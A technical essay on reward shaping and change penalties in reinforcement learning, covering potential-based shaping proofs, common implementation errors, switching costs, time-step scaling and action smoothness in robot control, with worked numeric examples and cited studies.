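Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so these terms cancel. In an infinite run with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, so every such run from s₀ receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀).

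Write Q(s,a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards, and Q′(s,a) for the same quantity with shaping. The sum gives

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The ranking of policies from a given starting state does not change either.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single steps around a loop can still earn shaping reward under this scheme, so it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns none. Suppose two states have potentials 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. Moving up earns 0.9 and moving down earns −1. From the lower state, a round trip has a discounted total of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. From the upper state, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19,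 and whatever the agent does next adds −0.81, which gives the same total of −1 that every other policy gets from there. An agent that maximises its return therefore gains nothing by looping, though one that looks one step ahead could still move up for the 0.9.

### Whether any other term is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: a shaping term that depends only on the transition must have the potential form if it is to preserve the optimal policies in every possible environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves them, but that is not an added term.) These environments include ones where any action can lead from any state to any other, which designers can usually rule out. For example, someone who builds a maze-solving agent may not know where the walls are, but does know that the agent can't jump across the map.

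Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that this knowledge mostly does not make other terms safe. They use tools from vector calculus, where a potential is like the height of a landscape and its gradient is the slope. In their version, the gradient of Φ is the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They call a reward conservative if it gives the same return on any two infinite runs from the same state.

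The gradient of a bounded potential is conservative, by the sum above. The reverse also holds. If all runs from s collect the same return, call that return −Φ(s). A run from s collects one reward R(s,a,s′) and then continues from s′, so −Φ(s) = R(s,a,s′) − γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives R(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the gradient of Φ.

Their theorem covers a designer who knows only that certain transitions are impossible. Any conservative term is safe for this designer. Only conservative terms are safe if the remaining transitions have "distinguishing actions", which means that whenever the environment might move from s to either of two states, one action could lead to the first and a different action to the second. The reason is clearest when the original reward is zero everywhere, because every policy is then optimal. If the agent can choose its path and the added term is not conservative,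 some policies collect more reward than others, and the others stop being optimal.

The maze satisfies the condition, and so does the machine, since its agent picks the next setting. An exception can occur only if there is a step that the agent cannot influence. Suppose every run begins with a random draw that is never repeated. A bonus for one outcome of the draw is not conservative, because the agent can collect different amounts in two runs from the same start, but it doesn't affect any of the agent's decisions.

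A designer who knows the exact transition probabilities can change the reward in more ways without changing the best policy. For example, averaging the can-collecting robot's rewards leaves its best policy unchanged, although this change is generally not a potential term. The average is correct for only one value of β. Joar Skalse and colleagues study a wider range of such changes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Jenner and colleagues note that these changes preserve optimal policies only for some dynamics.

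Checking every infinite run is impossible, so Jenner and colleagues also define a local test. It uses the curl, which is the difference in return between two routes of two steps each that share a start and an end. A conservative reward has zero curl everywhere. A reward with zero curl everywhere is guaranteed to be conservative if, after any two different steps out of a state, the two routes can meet again one step later.

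### The potential in the changeover table

The machine's changeover costs contain a potential. Set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = Φ(C) = −1. Every change then costs

2 + Φ(new) − Φ(old),

which is 2 − 1 = 1 from A to B, 2 + 1 = 3 from B to A, and 2 from B to C. (These are costs, so the potential changes sign when the agent subtracts them from its reward.) Without discounting, the total for a run is

2 × (number of changes) + Φ(last setting) − Φ(first setting).

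For A, B, A, B this gives 6 − 1 = 5, as before. With a fixed start and a fixed end, the total depends only on the number of changes. A factory that starts and ends every day in A could replace the table's charges of 1 for leaving A and 3 for coming back with a flat fee of 2 per change and get the same best schedules.

A potential can still change what an agent does if the agent looks only at the next reward or is only half-trained, even where it cannot change the best policy. With a flat fee of 2, the agent that got stuck in B would have gained nothing by changing to B.

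In the original table, both loops through the three settings cost 6. If the cost of changing from A to C rises from 1 to 4, the loop A→C→B→A costs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, while the opposite loop A→B→C→A still costs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Potential differences add up to zero around any loop, so no choice of Φ can remove the gap of 3. A machine that has to visit all three settings and return to A should now go to B first.

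One can still take out as much of the new table as a potential can explain. Jenner and colleagues prove that any reward on a finite set of transitions splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a "divergence-free" remainder, once one has chosen how much weight each transition gets. Without discounting and with equal weights, divergence-free means that at every setting the costs of leaving add up to the same number as the costs of arriving. For the new table the potential is Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0 and Φ(B) = −½. The remainder then splits again, into a cost common to both directions of a change and a part that depends on the direction:

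| Change | Cost | From the potential | Common to both directions | From the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1 | −½ | 2 | −½ |
| B→A | 3 | +½ | 2 | +½ |
| A→C | 4 | 0 | 3½ | +½ |
| C→A | 3 | 0 | 3½ | −½ |
| B→C | 2 | +½ | 2 | −½ |
| C→B | 2 | −½ | 2 | +½ |

Going round A→C→B→A adds the extra ½ to the machine's total penalty three times, and going the opposite way subtracts ½ three times, which accounts for the gap of 3. In the original table, the direction column would be all zeros.

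The same split shows how much of any changeover table can affect the best schedule. A table for n settings has n(n − 1) costs, and so n(n − 1) degrees of freedom. The potential accounts for n − 1 of them, the common costs for n(n − 1)/2 and the directional part for (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. For the eight product types on the household-appliance line, the count is 56 = 7 + 28 + 21. If the start and end are fixed and there is no discounting, the seven from the potential have no effect on the best schedule.

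Jenner and colleagues instead use the split to compare reward functions. Two rewards can differ at every transition and still be equivalent because one is a shaped version of the other. Their divergence-free remainders are then identical, so the distance between the remainders is zero. Of all the shaped versions of a reward, the remainder has the smallest weighted sum of squares.

### Losing the discount factor, and ending with a balance

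Small errors in the formula break the exact cancellation. A common error is to use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) even though the agent discounts. This version looks more natural because, under the correct formula, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of 10 receives a penalty of (1 − γ) × 10 at every step, and small improvements in potential can receive a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, a step from a potential of 10 receives a positive shaping reward only if the potential rises by more than 1.11.

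Without the discount factor every improvement earns a reward, but

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is the safe term. The remainder adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which encourages the agent to spend time in states with high potential. In the example with potentials 0 and 1, a round trip from the lower state now gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent is again rewarded for moving back and forth between the two states.

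The changeover table also has this leftover payment when γ is 0.9. Compared with a flat fee of 2 and a correct potential, the table costs 0.1 less for every step that ends with the machine in B or C. Suppose the machine is in A, a single order for B worth 1.5 arrives, and no more orders follow. Under the flat fee, the agent should skip the order because switching to B costs 2. Under the table, switching costs 1, so the agent should fill the order for a gain of 0.5 and stay in B forever. With discounting, the saving of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is the difference between the two switching costs.

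The other mistake concerns runs that end. The shaping terms sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and in a finite run the first term does not vanish. If final states have different potentials, the agent gets a bonus for ending in one instead of another. Even if they all share the same nonzero potential, γⁿ shrinks as the run gets longer when γ is below 1, so a positive potential rewards finishing early and a negative one rewards finishing late. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that this can change which policy is best. The usual fix is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, so that the sum is always −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot affect.

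The machine example shows the effect without any discounting. At the last step the machine is in A, and an order for C worth 1.5 arrives. With the table's costs, changing to C costs 1, so the agent gains 0.5. With the flat fee, it would lose 0.5. The two sets of costs differ only by a potential, but they lead to opposite decisions because the run stops before the machine has to return to A. If the owner adds a charge of 1 to the table for any run that finishes in B or C, both sets of costs lead to the same decision again. Adding the charge makes sense if the next shift has to start in A, since it then reflects a real cost, but not if the machine is going to be scrapped.

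### Potentials that depend on actions or on time

A designer may want to recommend actions as well as states. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action, with the term γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the next action. The terms cancel as before, but now

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a),

and the amount subtracted differs between the actions on offer. Suppose two actions have true values of 5 and 4, and the designer recommends the first by giving it a potential of 3 and the second a potential of 0. The shaped values are 2 and 4, so an agent that simply picks the highest shaped value takes the wrong action, and it does so because of a correct recommendation. The agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the largest Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

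The potential in the changeover table also depends on actions, since the agent chose the machine's setting. It needs no such correction, though, because the previous action is part of the augmented state. When the agent chooses its next action, the amount subtracted from Q is the potential of the current setting, which is the same for every option.

Potentials can also change during training, for instance when the designer learns more about the task. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the term γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s) preserves the optimal policies, under the same conditions on boundedness and endings. The potentials still cancel in the sum because the agent loses the same value on leaving a state that it received on arriving. If the designer revises a state's potential from 2 to 5 while the agent is in it, and subtracts the new value when the agent leaves, the agent loses 3 because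 of the revision alone.

This matters for the many agents that store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recomputes the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each reward is a correct shaping term for that potential. Each revision then gives the agent a slightly different learning problem, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the agent learns from a series of such problems.

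### Turning any advice into a potential

Writing a potential by hand means giving every state a number, and an expert may find it easier to say "moving right is good here". In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice into a potential. The agent keeps a second table, Φ(s,a), and learns it like an ordinary value function, with the negative of the advice as its reward. Once learning converges, Φ(s,a) equals minus the advice plus the average of γΦ(s′,a′). The shaping term γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) therefore equals the advice on average.

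They claimed that if Φ started at zero, the optimal policy would stay the same with no correction when choosing actions. This seems too good to be true, because converting the bicycle's progress reward would then make it harmless even though the agent would receive practically the same rewards as before.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan herself, found the mistake. The original proof gives the difference between the shaped and true values as Φ₀(s,a), the initial potential, which is zero. This holds only for the first state and action the agent encounters. At time t the remaining shaping terms add up to −Φₜ(s,a), so the agent must add back the current potential, as with any other potential over actions.

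They tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a discount factor of 0.3 and an expert whose bad advice gives a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. Simply adding this advice to the reward would change the best policy. An agent next to the goal could earn 1 by stepping into it, but it could earn 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + … ≈ 1.10 by stepping away and back forever. Over 50 runs, the agent with the 2015 method did not settle on the best policy, even with more exploration at the start, but the agent with the correction did. The original experiments could not have shown this failure because they used only helpful advice.

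However, when the expert instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without any advice. Positive advice lowers Φ over time, so the value the agent adds back when choosing an action is lower than the value it used earlier to shape the reward. This difference discourages the actions the expert recommended.

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed leaving the reward unchanged. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the original reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the largest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a). The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice no longer affects the choice. PIES found the best policy despite the bad advice. With good advice, it beat unassisted learning on a 20 by 20 grid and on a pole-balancing task, though only slightly on the grid.

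This fix is sound, but the experiments make it look somewhat better than it is. On the small grid, the experimenters picked the best value for each case, so the weight fell to zero within 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Somebody who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to guess the value.

### What a potential does for learning speed

The theorems establish which policies are optimal, but not how soon an agent finds one. Wiewiora partly answered that question in 2003 by showing that an agent that keeps its values in a table and learns with shaping behaves exactly like one that learns without it but starts with Φ(s) added to each initial value, as long as the agent's choices depend only on the differences between action values. In that setting, a fixed potential serves only as an initial estimate of how good each state is.

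Even using the true optimal values as the potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 25 by 25 grid. Every optimal action earned a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action earned less, so the agent could tell them apart at once. But agents that started with all values at 1, or all at −1, did not find the best policy within 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action, perhaps many times, before the values fall far enough to compare. An agent that starts at −1 may settle on the first poor action it tries, because even a slightly negative reward is higher than the starting value.

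An agent with a starting value of 0 converged quickly but took a long time to become stable, because it couldn't distinguish optimal actions from untried ones. The paper reports the best results with a starting value of 0.01, but this is probably a typo for -0.01, since the paper's argument implies a value slightly below zero.

The first update explains this. If all values start at q, the value of an action rises after its first trial only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q. This should happen only for good actions. Changing the initial values is hard when they come from a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of all non-terminal states raises the reward of every step between them by b. If an ordinary step earns r, the right increase is b = (1 − γ)q − r. With γ = 0.95, q = 1 and r = 0, this gives b = 0.05 and lowers the potential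 by 1, which cancels the starting value.

The formula was tested on a grid where the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. For each of the starting values −1, 0 and 1, only the agents with the matching shift found the best policy within 250,000 steps. The others showed no improvement, although the potential ranked the states perfectly in every case.

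The matching shift worked less reliably when every step instead gave a reward of -1. For a starting value of 0, the shift lowers the potentials by 20. Any ending then returns the agent to a potential of zero and earns it roughly 20, even if the experimenters cut the episode off after 250 steps. Some runs learned to go back to wherever a previous episode had run out of time. The experiment used five runs per setting on a small grid, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks. With neural networks, the right shift also helped on a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, but it mattered less for balancing the pole.

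Designers can also learn the potential from data, such as scores for whole sequences or estimates of progress in a chain of reasoning. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) ask a model that interprets images and text which of two images of a simulated robot arm is closer to the goal, then train a potential on its answers. They keep the potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which earns 1, is always worthwhile.

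The model's answers were often wrong. On a task where the arm presses a button, it picked the correct image 59.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. Shaping with these answers still led to the best policy faster than the task's hand-designed reward. On this task and one with a window, all five runs converged within 200,000 steps. Shaping also improved on the plain reward in three simulated kitchen tasks, but more slowly and less reliably, even though 60% to 75% of the answers there were correct. On two other tasks, where the model did no better than chance, shaping helped only slightly.

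A more informative comparison adds the same kind of learned score directly to the reward. This interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks, because the agent could earn more reward by exploiting the model's mistakes. With potentials, a mistake should slow learning but not make the final policy worse. Müller and Kudenko checked this by replacing the model with a source of labels whose accuracy they could set. Agents eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong, and accuracies from 60% upwards sped up learning. Müller and Kudenko contradict themselves about accuracies below 50%. They describe these runs as worse than unshaped learning early on, but then report that all the shaped runs did better.

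In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a harder exploration problem, an agent rarely scores unless it gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) used PIES and two potential-based methods to guarantee that this bonus would not change the best policy. They report that none of the three did better than the plain bonus, which has no such guarantee. One of the potential-based methods adds bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the end. To cancel a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, it has to subtract 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000. Episodes in the game are long, so deductions of that size may partly explain this result.

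Forbes and colleagues therefore dropped the potential form. If the best action in a state is worth 5 and another is worth 2, a bonus of 1 for the second doesn't change which action is best. No potential over states could favour one action this way. Their method estimates each action's value in the game itself and changes the bonus only where it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, or break a tie between equally good actions. They report that this did beat the plain bonus.

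This correction doesn't contradict the converse proved in 1999, because it depends on the values of one particular game, while the converse concerns terms that must be safe in every environment. In practice those values are the agent's own estimates, and Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee also assumes that training ends in a stable policy. A potential preserves the optimal policies without relying on value estimates or on training ending in a stable policy.

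## How the form of a change penalty decides what is penalised

Apart from its potential, the machine's original changeover table is a flat fee of 2 per change. A flat fee suits settings that have no natural order, such as paint colours. Now give the machine a speed dial. Its designer has to decide how the charge should grow with the size of a change. Three forms are common: a fixed charge for any change, the absolute difference between the old and new speeds, and the squared difference. With a weight of 1 each, taking the dial from 0 to 10 costs:

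| Penalty | One jump of 10 | Ten steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | 1 | 10 |
| Absolute difference | 10 | 10 |
| Squared difference | 100 | 10 |

If an agent covers a distance D in n equal steps, the total penalty is n with a fixed penalty of 1 per step, D with the absolute difference and D²/n with the squared difference. The fixed penalty therefore encourages the agent to wait and then cover the distance in one step.

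Without discounting, the absolute difference gives both routes the same total penalty. As long as the dial only rises, the penalties are undiscounted potential differences, so the intermediate settings cancel in the sum. If the dial overshoots by 2 and comes back, the total rises by 4. Discounting reduces the penalty for later changes. With γ = 0.9, the ten small steps add up to a penalty of about 6.5, while a jump at the start is still penalised by 10.

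The squared difference encourages the agent to spread a change over many small steps. A thousand steps of 0.01 add up to a penalty of only 0.1, so this penalty cannot stop a large change that the agent makes slowly. Raising the weight doesn't help if the agent has time to divide the change further. A designer who objects to high speeds, and not just to sudden changes in speed, needs a penalty on the speed itself. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from a library for training simulated robots, has a separate term that penalises a value itself in this way, by adding up how far each joint is from its default position.

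A dial that alternates between 0 and 1 for ten changes receives a total penalty of 10 under each of the three penalties, the same as a dial that rises by ten unit steps. The difference between successive changes distinguishes the two cases. It is always 0 when the dial rises steadily and always 2 or −2 when it alternates, and the nine squared values in the alternating case add up to 36. mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation of another robot-training library, lists this squared second difference alongside the ordinary squared difference. It involves three consecutive actions, so the state has to store two past actions.

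### How an agent with a task responds

When a task reward gives the agent a reason to move, each penalty produces a different pattern of movement. Suppose the dial is at 0, the right speed has just become 10, and ten steps remain. At each step, the agent loses the square of the gap between the dial and the right speed after its move. Rewards are not discounted, and each change penalty has a weight of 20.

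With the fixed charge, the agent jumps straight to 10. Closing a gap g saves 10g² over the ten steps, so the agent fully closes any gap larger than √2 (about 1.41) and ignores smaller ones.

When the penalty uses the absolute difference, the agent moves to 9 at once and stays there. It has no reason to delay, because the penalty for the move is the same whenever it happens. It stops at 9 because narrowing a gap g slightly saves 20g per unit of movement but adds a penalty of 20 per unit, so moving is worthwhile only while g is above 1.

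With the squared difference, the agent responds to every gap, however small, but moves only to about 2 at first. It closes roughly a fifth of the remaining gap at each early step and less towards the end, when little time is left to benefit, and finishes at about 8.1.

Control theorists have names for these patterns. *Asymptotic Optimal Tracking* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of control for an agent following a moving target. In impulse control, the agent makes separate jumps. Singular control also allows continual tiny corrections, and in regular control the agent chooses its speed. *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Optimal Tracking* (2015) covers combinations, such as an agent that is penalised for its speed at all times and receives both a fixed and a proportional penalty for each jump.

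The fixed part of a change penalty makes separate jumps worthwhile. *Irreversible investment with fixed adjustment costs* (2018) points out that the best policy in its investment problem consists of jumps because every investment carries a fixed cost. With only a proportional cost, one would have to look for the best policy among singular controls. In the model of *Long-Term Average Impulse and Singular Control of a Growth Model with Two Revenue Sources* (2026), a policy of small, frequent jumps, which the paper calls "chattering", can get arbitrarily close to the best reward when there is no fixed cost, but a fixed cost makes such a policy expensive.

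The forms also differ in how much error a heavier penalty produces. Suppose the right speed follows a random walk, and the agent corrects its speed whenever the error reaches about δ, which takes a time of order δ². With a penalty of λ per unit of movement, corrections add about λδ/δ² = λ/δ to the total penalty per unit of time, while squared errors add about δ². The two balance when δ is near λ^(1/3), so λ has to rise eightfold to double the typical error. *Singular Tracking of Fractional Brownian Motion under Proportional Costs* (2026) starts from the same kind of estimate for a wider class of random targets. With a fixed penalty K per correction, corrections add about K/δ² per unit of time and the balance is near K^(1/4), so K has to rise sixteenfold to double the error.

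### Halving the time step

A simulated robot might choose an action 50 times a second or 200 times. The same motion then consists of different numbers of steps, and the total penalty can change even if the robot behaves identically. Let u(t) be a smooth command, u′(t) its rate of change and h the time step. Each difference is about u′(t)h, so

Σ (u(t+h) − u(t))² ≈ Σ u′(t)²h² ≈ h ∫ u′(t)² dt.

Halving h roughly halves the total. Each change is half as large, so its square is a quarter as large, and there are twice as many changes.

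Independent jitter behaves in the opposite way. If every action contains fresh noise with variance s², the expected squared difference between two neighbouring noise values is 2s², whatever the time step. A run of length T has T/h steps, for a total of 2s²T/h, so halving h doubles it. The other forms of penalty respond as follows:

| Total penalty when h halves | Smooth, steady change | Independent jitter | One sudden jump |
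|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | doubles | doubles | same |
| Absolute difference | same | doubles | same |
| Squared difference | halves | doubles | same |

Suppose the dial rises steadily from 0 to 10 in one second, with independent jitter of standard deviation 0.1 added at each step. At 10 steps a second, the squared penalty totals 10 for the rise and 0.2 for the jitter. At 50 steps a second, it totals 2 for the rise and 1 for the jitter. The higher step rate therefore increases the jitter's share of the penalty from about 2% to a third. This matters during training because many agents explore by adding fresh noise to each action.

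The penalty for smooth motion stays constant if the weight is proportional to 1/h, so the weight should double when the time step h halves. In the example, the weight increases fivefold, which restores the penalty of 10 for the rise but raises the penalty for jitter to 5. Keeping the penalty for jitter constant requires a weight proportional to h. No single weight keeps both constant, so the designer has to decide which kind of change the penalty should discourage.

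Some libraries also multiply every reward by the time step h. mjlab does this by default, and according to its documentation, a task then has the same expected return at 50 steps a second as at 200. This is true for a term such as squared motor force, which has a similar size at every step however short the steps are, but not for the squared difference between smooth actions. The documentation defines that term without dividing the difference by h, so the total is about h² ∫ u′(t)² dt and falls by a factor of 16 between 50 and 200 steps a second. To keep the total penalty the same when h changes, the weight should be proportional to 1/h² for smooth motion but can stay the same for jitter. Isaac Lab describes its version as a penalty on the rate of change of the actions, but its code also squares the difference without dividing by h.

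A fixed charge for rare switches needs no rescaling, for the same reason that Müller and colleagues didn't change their setup costs when they reduced the batch size. If the library multiplies the charge by h anyway, the designer has to divide it by h first.

The discount factor has to change with the time step as well. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets γ to 0.25 per second, which is about 0.95 per step of 40 milliseconds and 0.85 per step of 120 milliseconds. An agent that kept 0.95 at the longer step would have a horizon three times as long in seconds. It would switch more readily, because the penalty for a switch is immediate and the benefit comes later.

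### A fixed charge as a threshold

If setting B gives 0.3 more reward per step than setting A and each switch carries a penalty of 1, switching to B is worthwhile only if the advantage lasts at least four steps. If the machine later has to return to A because A becomes better again, the agent is penalised twice, so the advantage must last at least seven steps. Between these thresholds, the best action depends on which setting the machine is already in. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid constantly turning the heating on and off.

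Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, use a fixed penalty to protect an agent from its own errors. Their agent recommends items to a user whose satisfaction changes slowly and is hard to estimate. "Choc" items attract more engagement now but lower satisfaction, while "Kale" items do the opposite. The two recommendations often have nearly the same long-term value, so small errors can make the worse one look better. Mladenov and colleagues therefore subtract a fictitious cost T whenever the agent changes its action. The agent repeats an action until the accumulated advantage of switching exceeds T, and an accumulated advantage is easier to distinguish from noise than the advantage of a single step.

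The charge also makes the agent miss some worthwhile switches. For problems with two actions, Mladenov and colleagues bound the regret, which is the return lost compared with the best policy for the original reward. They assume that an action's optimal value changes by at most L from one step to the next. In the worst case, the two actions are tied when the agent chooses, and then one gains L per step while the other loses L. The gap is 2L after one step, 4L after two and so on. Let κ be the number of steps k at which the discounted losses add up to the charge:

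2L(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + … + kγᵏ) = T.

The regret is then less than

2κL/(1 − γ).

The proof considers a policy that incurs no penalty for switching but waits to switch until its total loss from waiting reaches T. This policy loses at most about 2κL at any step, and the discounted sum of these losses gives the bound. An agent that incurs a penalty of T by switching at the start of the wait does at least as well as this policy.

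With L = 0.01, T = 1 and γ = 0.99, κ is just under 10 and the bound is about 20, or 0.2 per step. When γ is close to 1, κ is roughly √(T/L), so quadrupling the charge only doubles the bound. If the charge is very large, the discounted losses never reach T, so the equation has no solution and the bound does not apply.

A simpler method is to hold every action for k steps. The corresponding bound is 2kL/(1 − γ), the same formula with a k that the designer picks. Holding is less flexible, because an agent can't react to a sudden event mid-hold, while an agent with a switching charge can react at once if enough is at stake. But holding worked better in Mladenov and colleagues' simulations, improving performance by up to a factor of almost two. Switching charges of 1 to 3 brought modest gains, and policies with too strong a penalty did worse than those with none. Mladenov and colleagues suspect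 that holding also helped the agent collect better training data.

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) treat the same kind of cost as a margin. Their agent chooses among options, which are policies that each run for a while before stopping. The advantage A of the current option is its value minus the value of choosing again. If choosing again means picking the best option, A is never positive, so the agent never values continuing above stopping. Adding a cost η for each stop replaces A with A + η in the learning rule. If the current option is worth 9.99 and the best one is worth 10, then A = −0.01. With η = 0.02, the sum is 0.01, so training makes the option less likely to stop. The agent gives up an option only when an alternative is better by more than η.

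Longer options also spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability q at each step, its average cost per step is (1 − γq)η. With γ = 0.99, this average is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

Harb and colleagues tested this on four Atari games. Without the cost, the options ended up stopping at every step. In the maze-like game *Amidar*, adding the cost made them stop mainly at intersections, where the agent has to choose a direction. In the version that counts only the immediate cost of stopping, raising η from 0 to 0.02 improved the final score in all four games, from 512 to 880 in *Amidar* and from 2,625 to 20,100 in *Hero*. Raising it further to 0.03 lowered all four scores. When the agent also counted future stopping costs, the scores varied erratically with η. In *Asterix*, they were 700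 at 0.010 and 8,700 at 0.025. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so the scores are better evidence for having some margin than for a particular value of η.

A fixed penalty can also apply to each decision rather than each change. In *TARC* (2025), a robot's policy chooses both an action and the number of steps for which to hold it. Each choice reduces the reward by a constant c, even if the policy chooses the same action again. The constant comes from a limit on how often the robot may consult its policy. The robot can reduce its total penalty by holding actions for longer when little is happening.

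### Bounded rewards for smoothness

A designer can also reward small changes instead of penalising large ones. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach given positions under lunar gravity. For each joint they compute

exp(−|aₜ − aₜ₋₁|/σ),

with σ = 0.25, and average the results over the legs and over the arm. The term is 1 when the action stays the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. Changes of 0.025, 0.25 and 1 lose about 10%, 63% and 98% of the available reward.

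The loss is nearly proportional to the size of the change when changes are small, as with the absolute difference, and levels off when they are large, as with a fixed charge. On the speed dial with σ = 1, one jump of 10 loses almost exactly 1, while ten unit steps lose 6.3 in total. The bounded reward therefore favours the jump, unlike the squared penalty that it often replaces. It also gives an agent that already makes very large changes almost no reason to make them slightly smaller. If the rate doubles from 50 to 100 steps a second, σ would have to fall from 0.25 to 0.125 to keep the loss per step the same for the same speed of motion.

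Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues chose a bounded reward because of how their training method enforces safety limits. When the robot breaks a limit, the method multiplies its current and future rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is up to 0.25 for most limits and 1 for the most serious ones, such as falling over. They argue that a negative smoothness term would shrink by the same factor, so jerky motion would be penalised less when it breaks a limit. They therefore make every reward term positive or zero.

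This solves only part of the problem. With w as the weight, the smoothness reward is

w exp(−|Δ|/σ) = w − w[1 − exp(−|Δ|/σ)],

which is a constant bonus minus a bounded penalty. The factor 1 − δ shrinks the penalty here as well, so a jerk that normally loses 0.1 loses only 0.075 when δ = 0.25. The constant bonus is what makes the difference. It helps keep the total reward positive, so the agent always loses something by breaking a limit and can't gain by cutting short a run of negative rewards.

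The constant also rewards staying alive. The weights are 0.2 per second for the legs and 0.25 for the arm, so a robot that keeps its actions constant earns 4.5 over a ten-second episode without approaching its target. Two similar rewards for using little power can add another 7 if the robot stands still. Reaching and holding the target pose earns up to 5 per second, so the robot can still earn more by moving. The bonus is fairly harmless in this task, because the episode doesn't end when the arm reaches its target and the robot is supposed to stay upright anyway.

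The constant can do harm if success ends the episode. Suppose an agent earns 0.02 per step for keeping still, γ is 0.99, and reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Standing still forever earns a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. Subtracting the constant turns the term into a penalty and removes this incentive, but it can give the agent a reason to end the episode early. An agent that hasn't yet learned to move smoothly loses reward at every step, and may do better by falling over at once if there is no penalty for a fall. mjlab has separate terms for survival and failure, so a designer can set these incentives directly instead of relying on the smoothness reward.

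## Action-smoothness penalties in robot control

A controller that learns from a task reward alone often jumps between actions even when its surroundings barely change. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays the video game *Pong* well but keeps shaking its bat up and down. This is harmless in *Pong*, but on a robot such shaking wears out mechanical parts, wastes energy and can make the machine unsafe.

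Oscillation can also stop a robot from completing its task. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to bring the tip of a robot arm to a target and keep it within 10 cm for one second. Without smoothing, the policy succeeded in every simulated trial. On the real arm, it oscillated more than in simulation and succeeded on only 3 of 36 targets.

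### Why controllers oscillate

Rapid switching is sometimes the best response to the reward. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need*, explain this with a result from control theory. Suppose a motor accepts commands a between −1 and 1, and the command enters the equations of motion linearly. At any moment the command adds pa to the agent's future reward, where p is a number that depends on the state. Without a penalty on commands, the best command is 1 whenever p is positive and −1 whenever p is negative, so a tiny change in p can flip the motor from full power forwards to full power in reverse. Control theorists call this bang-bang control. With a penalty of a², the agent maximises pa − a², and the best command is p/2 (or the nearest limit if p/2 is out of range), which changes gradually as p does.

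Seyde and colleagues found that, on several standard benchmarks, agents free to choose any command mostly used the extremes. Agents limited to those two extremes did about as well on most tasks, possibly because the robot's inertia smooths out the jumps between them.

Oscillation can also come from errors in value estimates. Many algorithms train two networks, a critic that estimates the value of each action and an actor that learns to pick actions with high estimates. *POISE* (2026) plots a critic's estimates for a simulated one-legged hopper. The estimates form several ridges, and the action with the highest estimate jumps from one ridge to another between steps. Chen and colleagues add that some algorithms make this worse by rewarding the policy for behaving randomly, which helps it explore.

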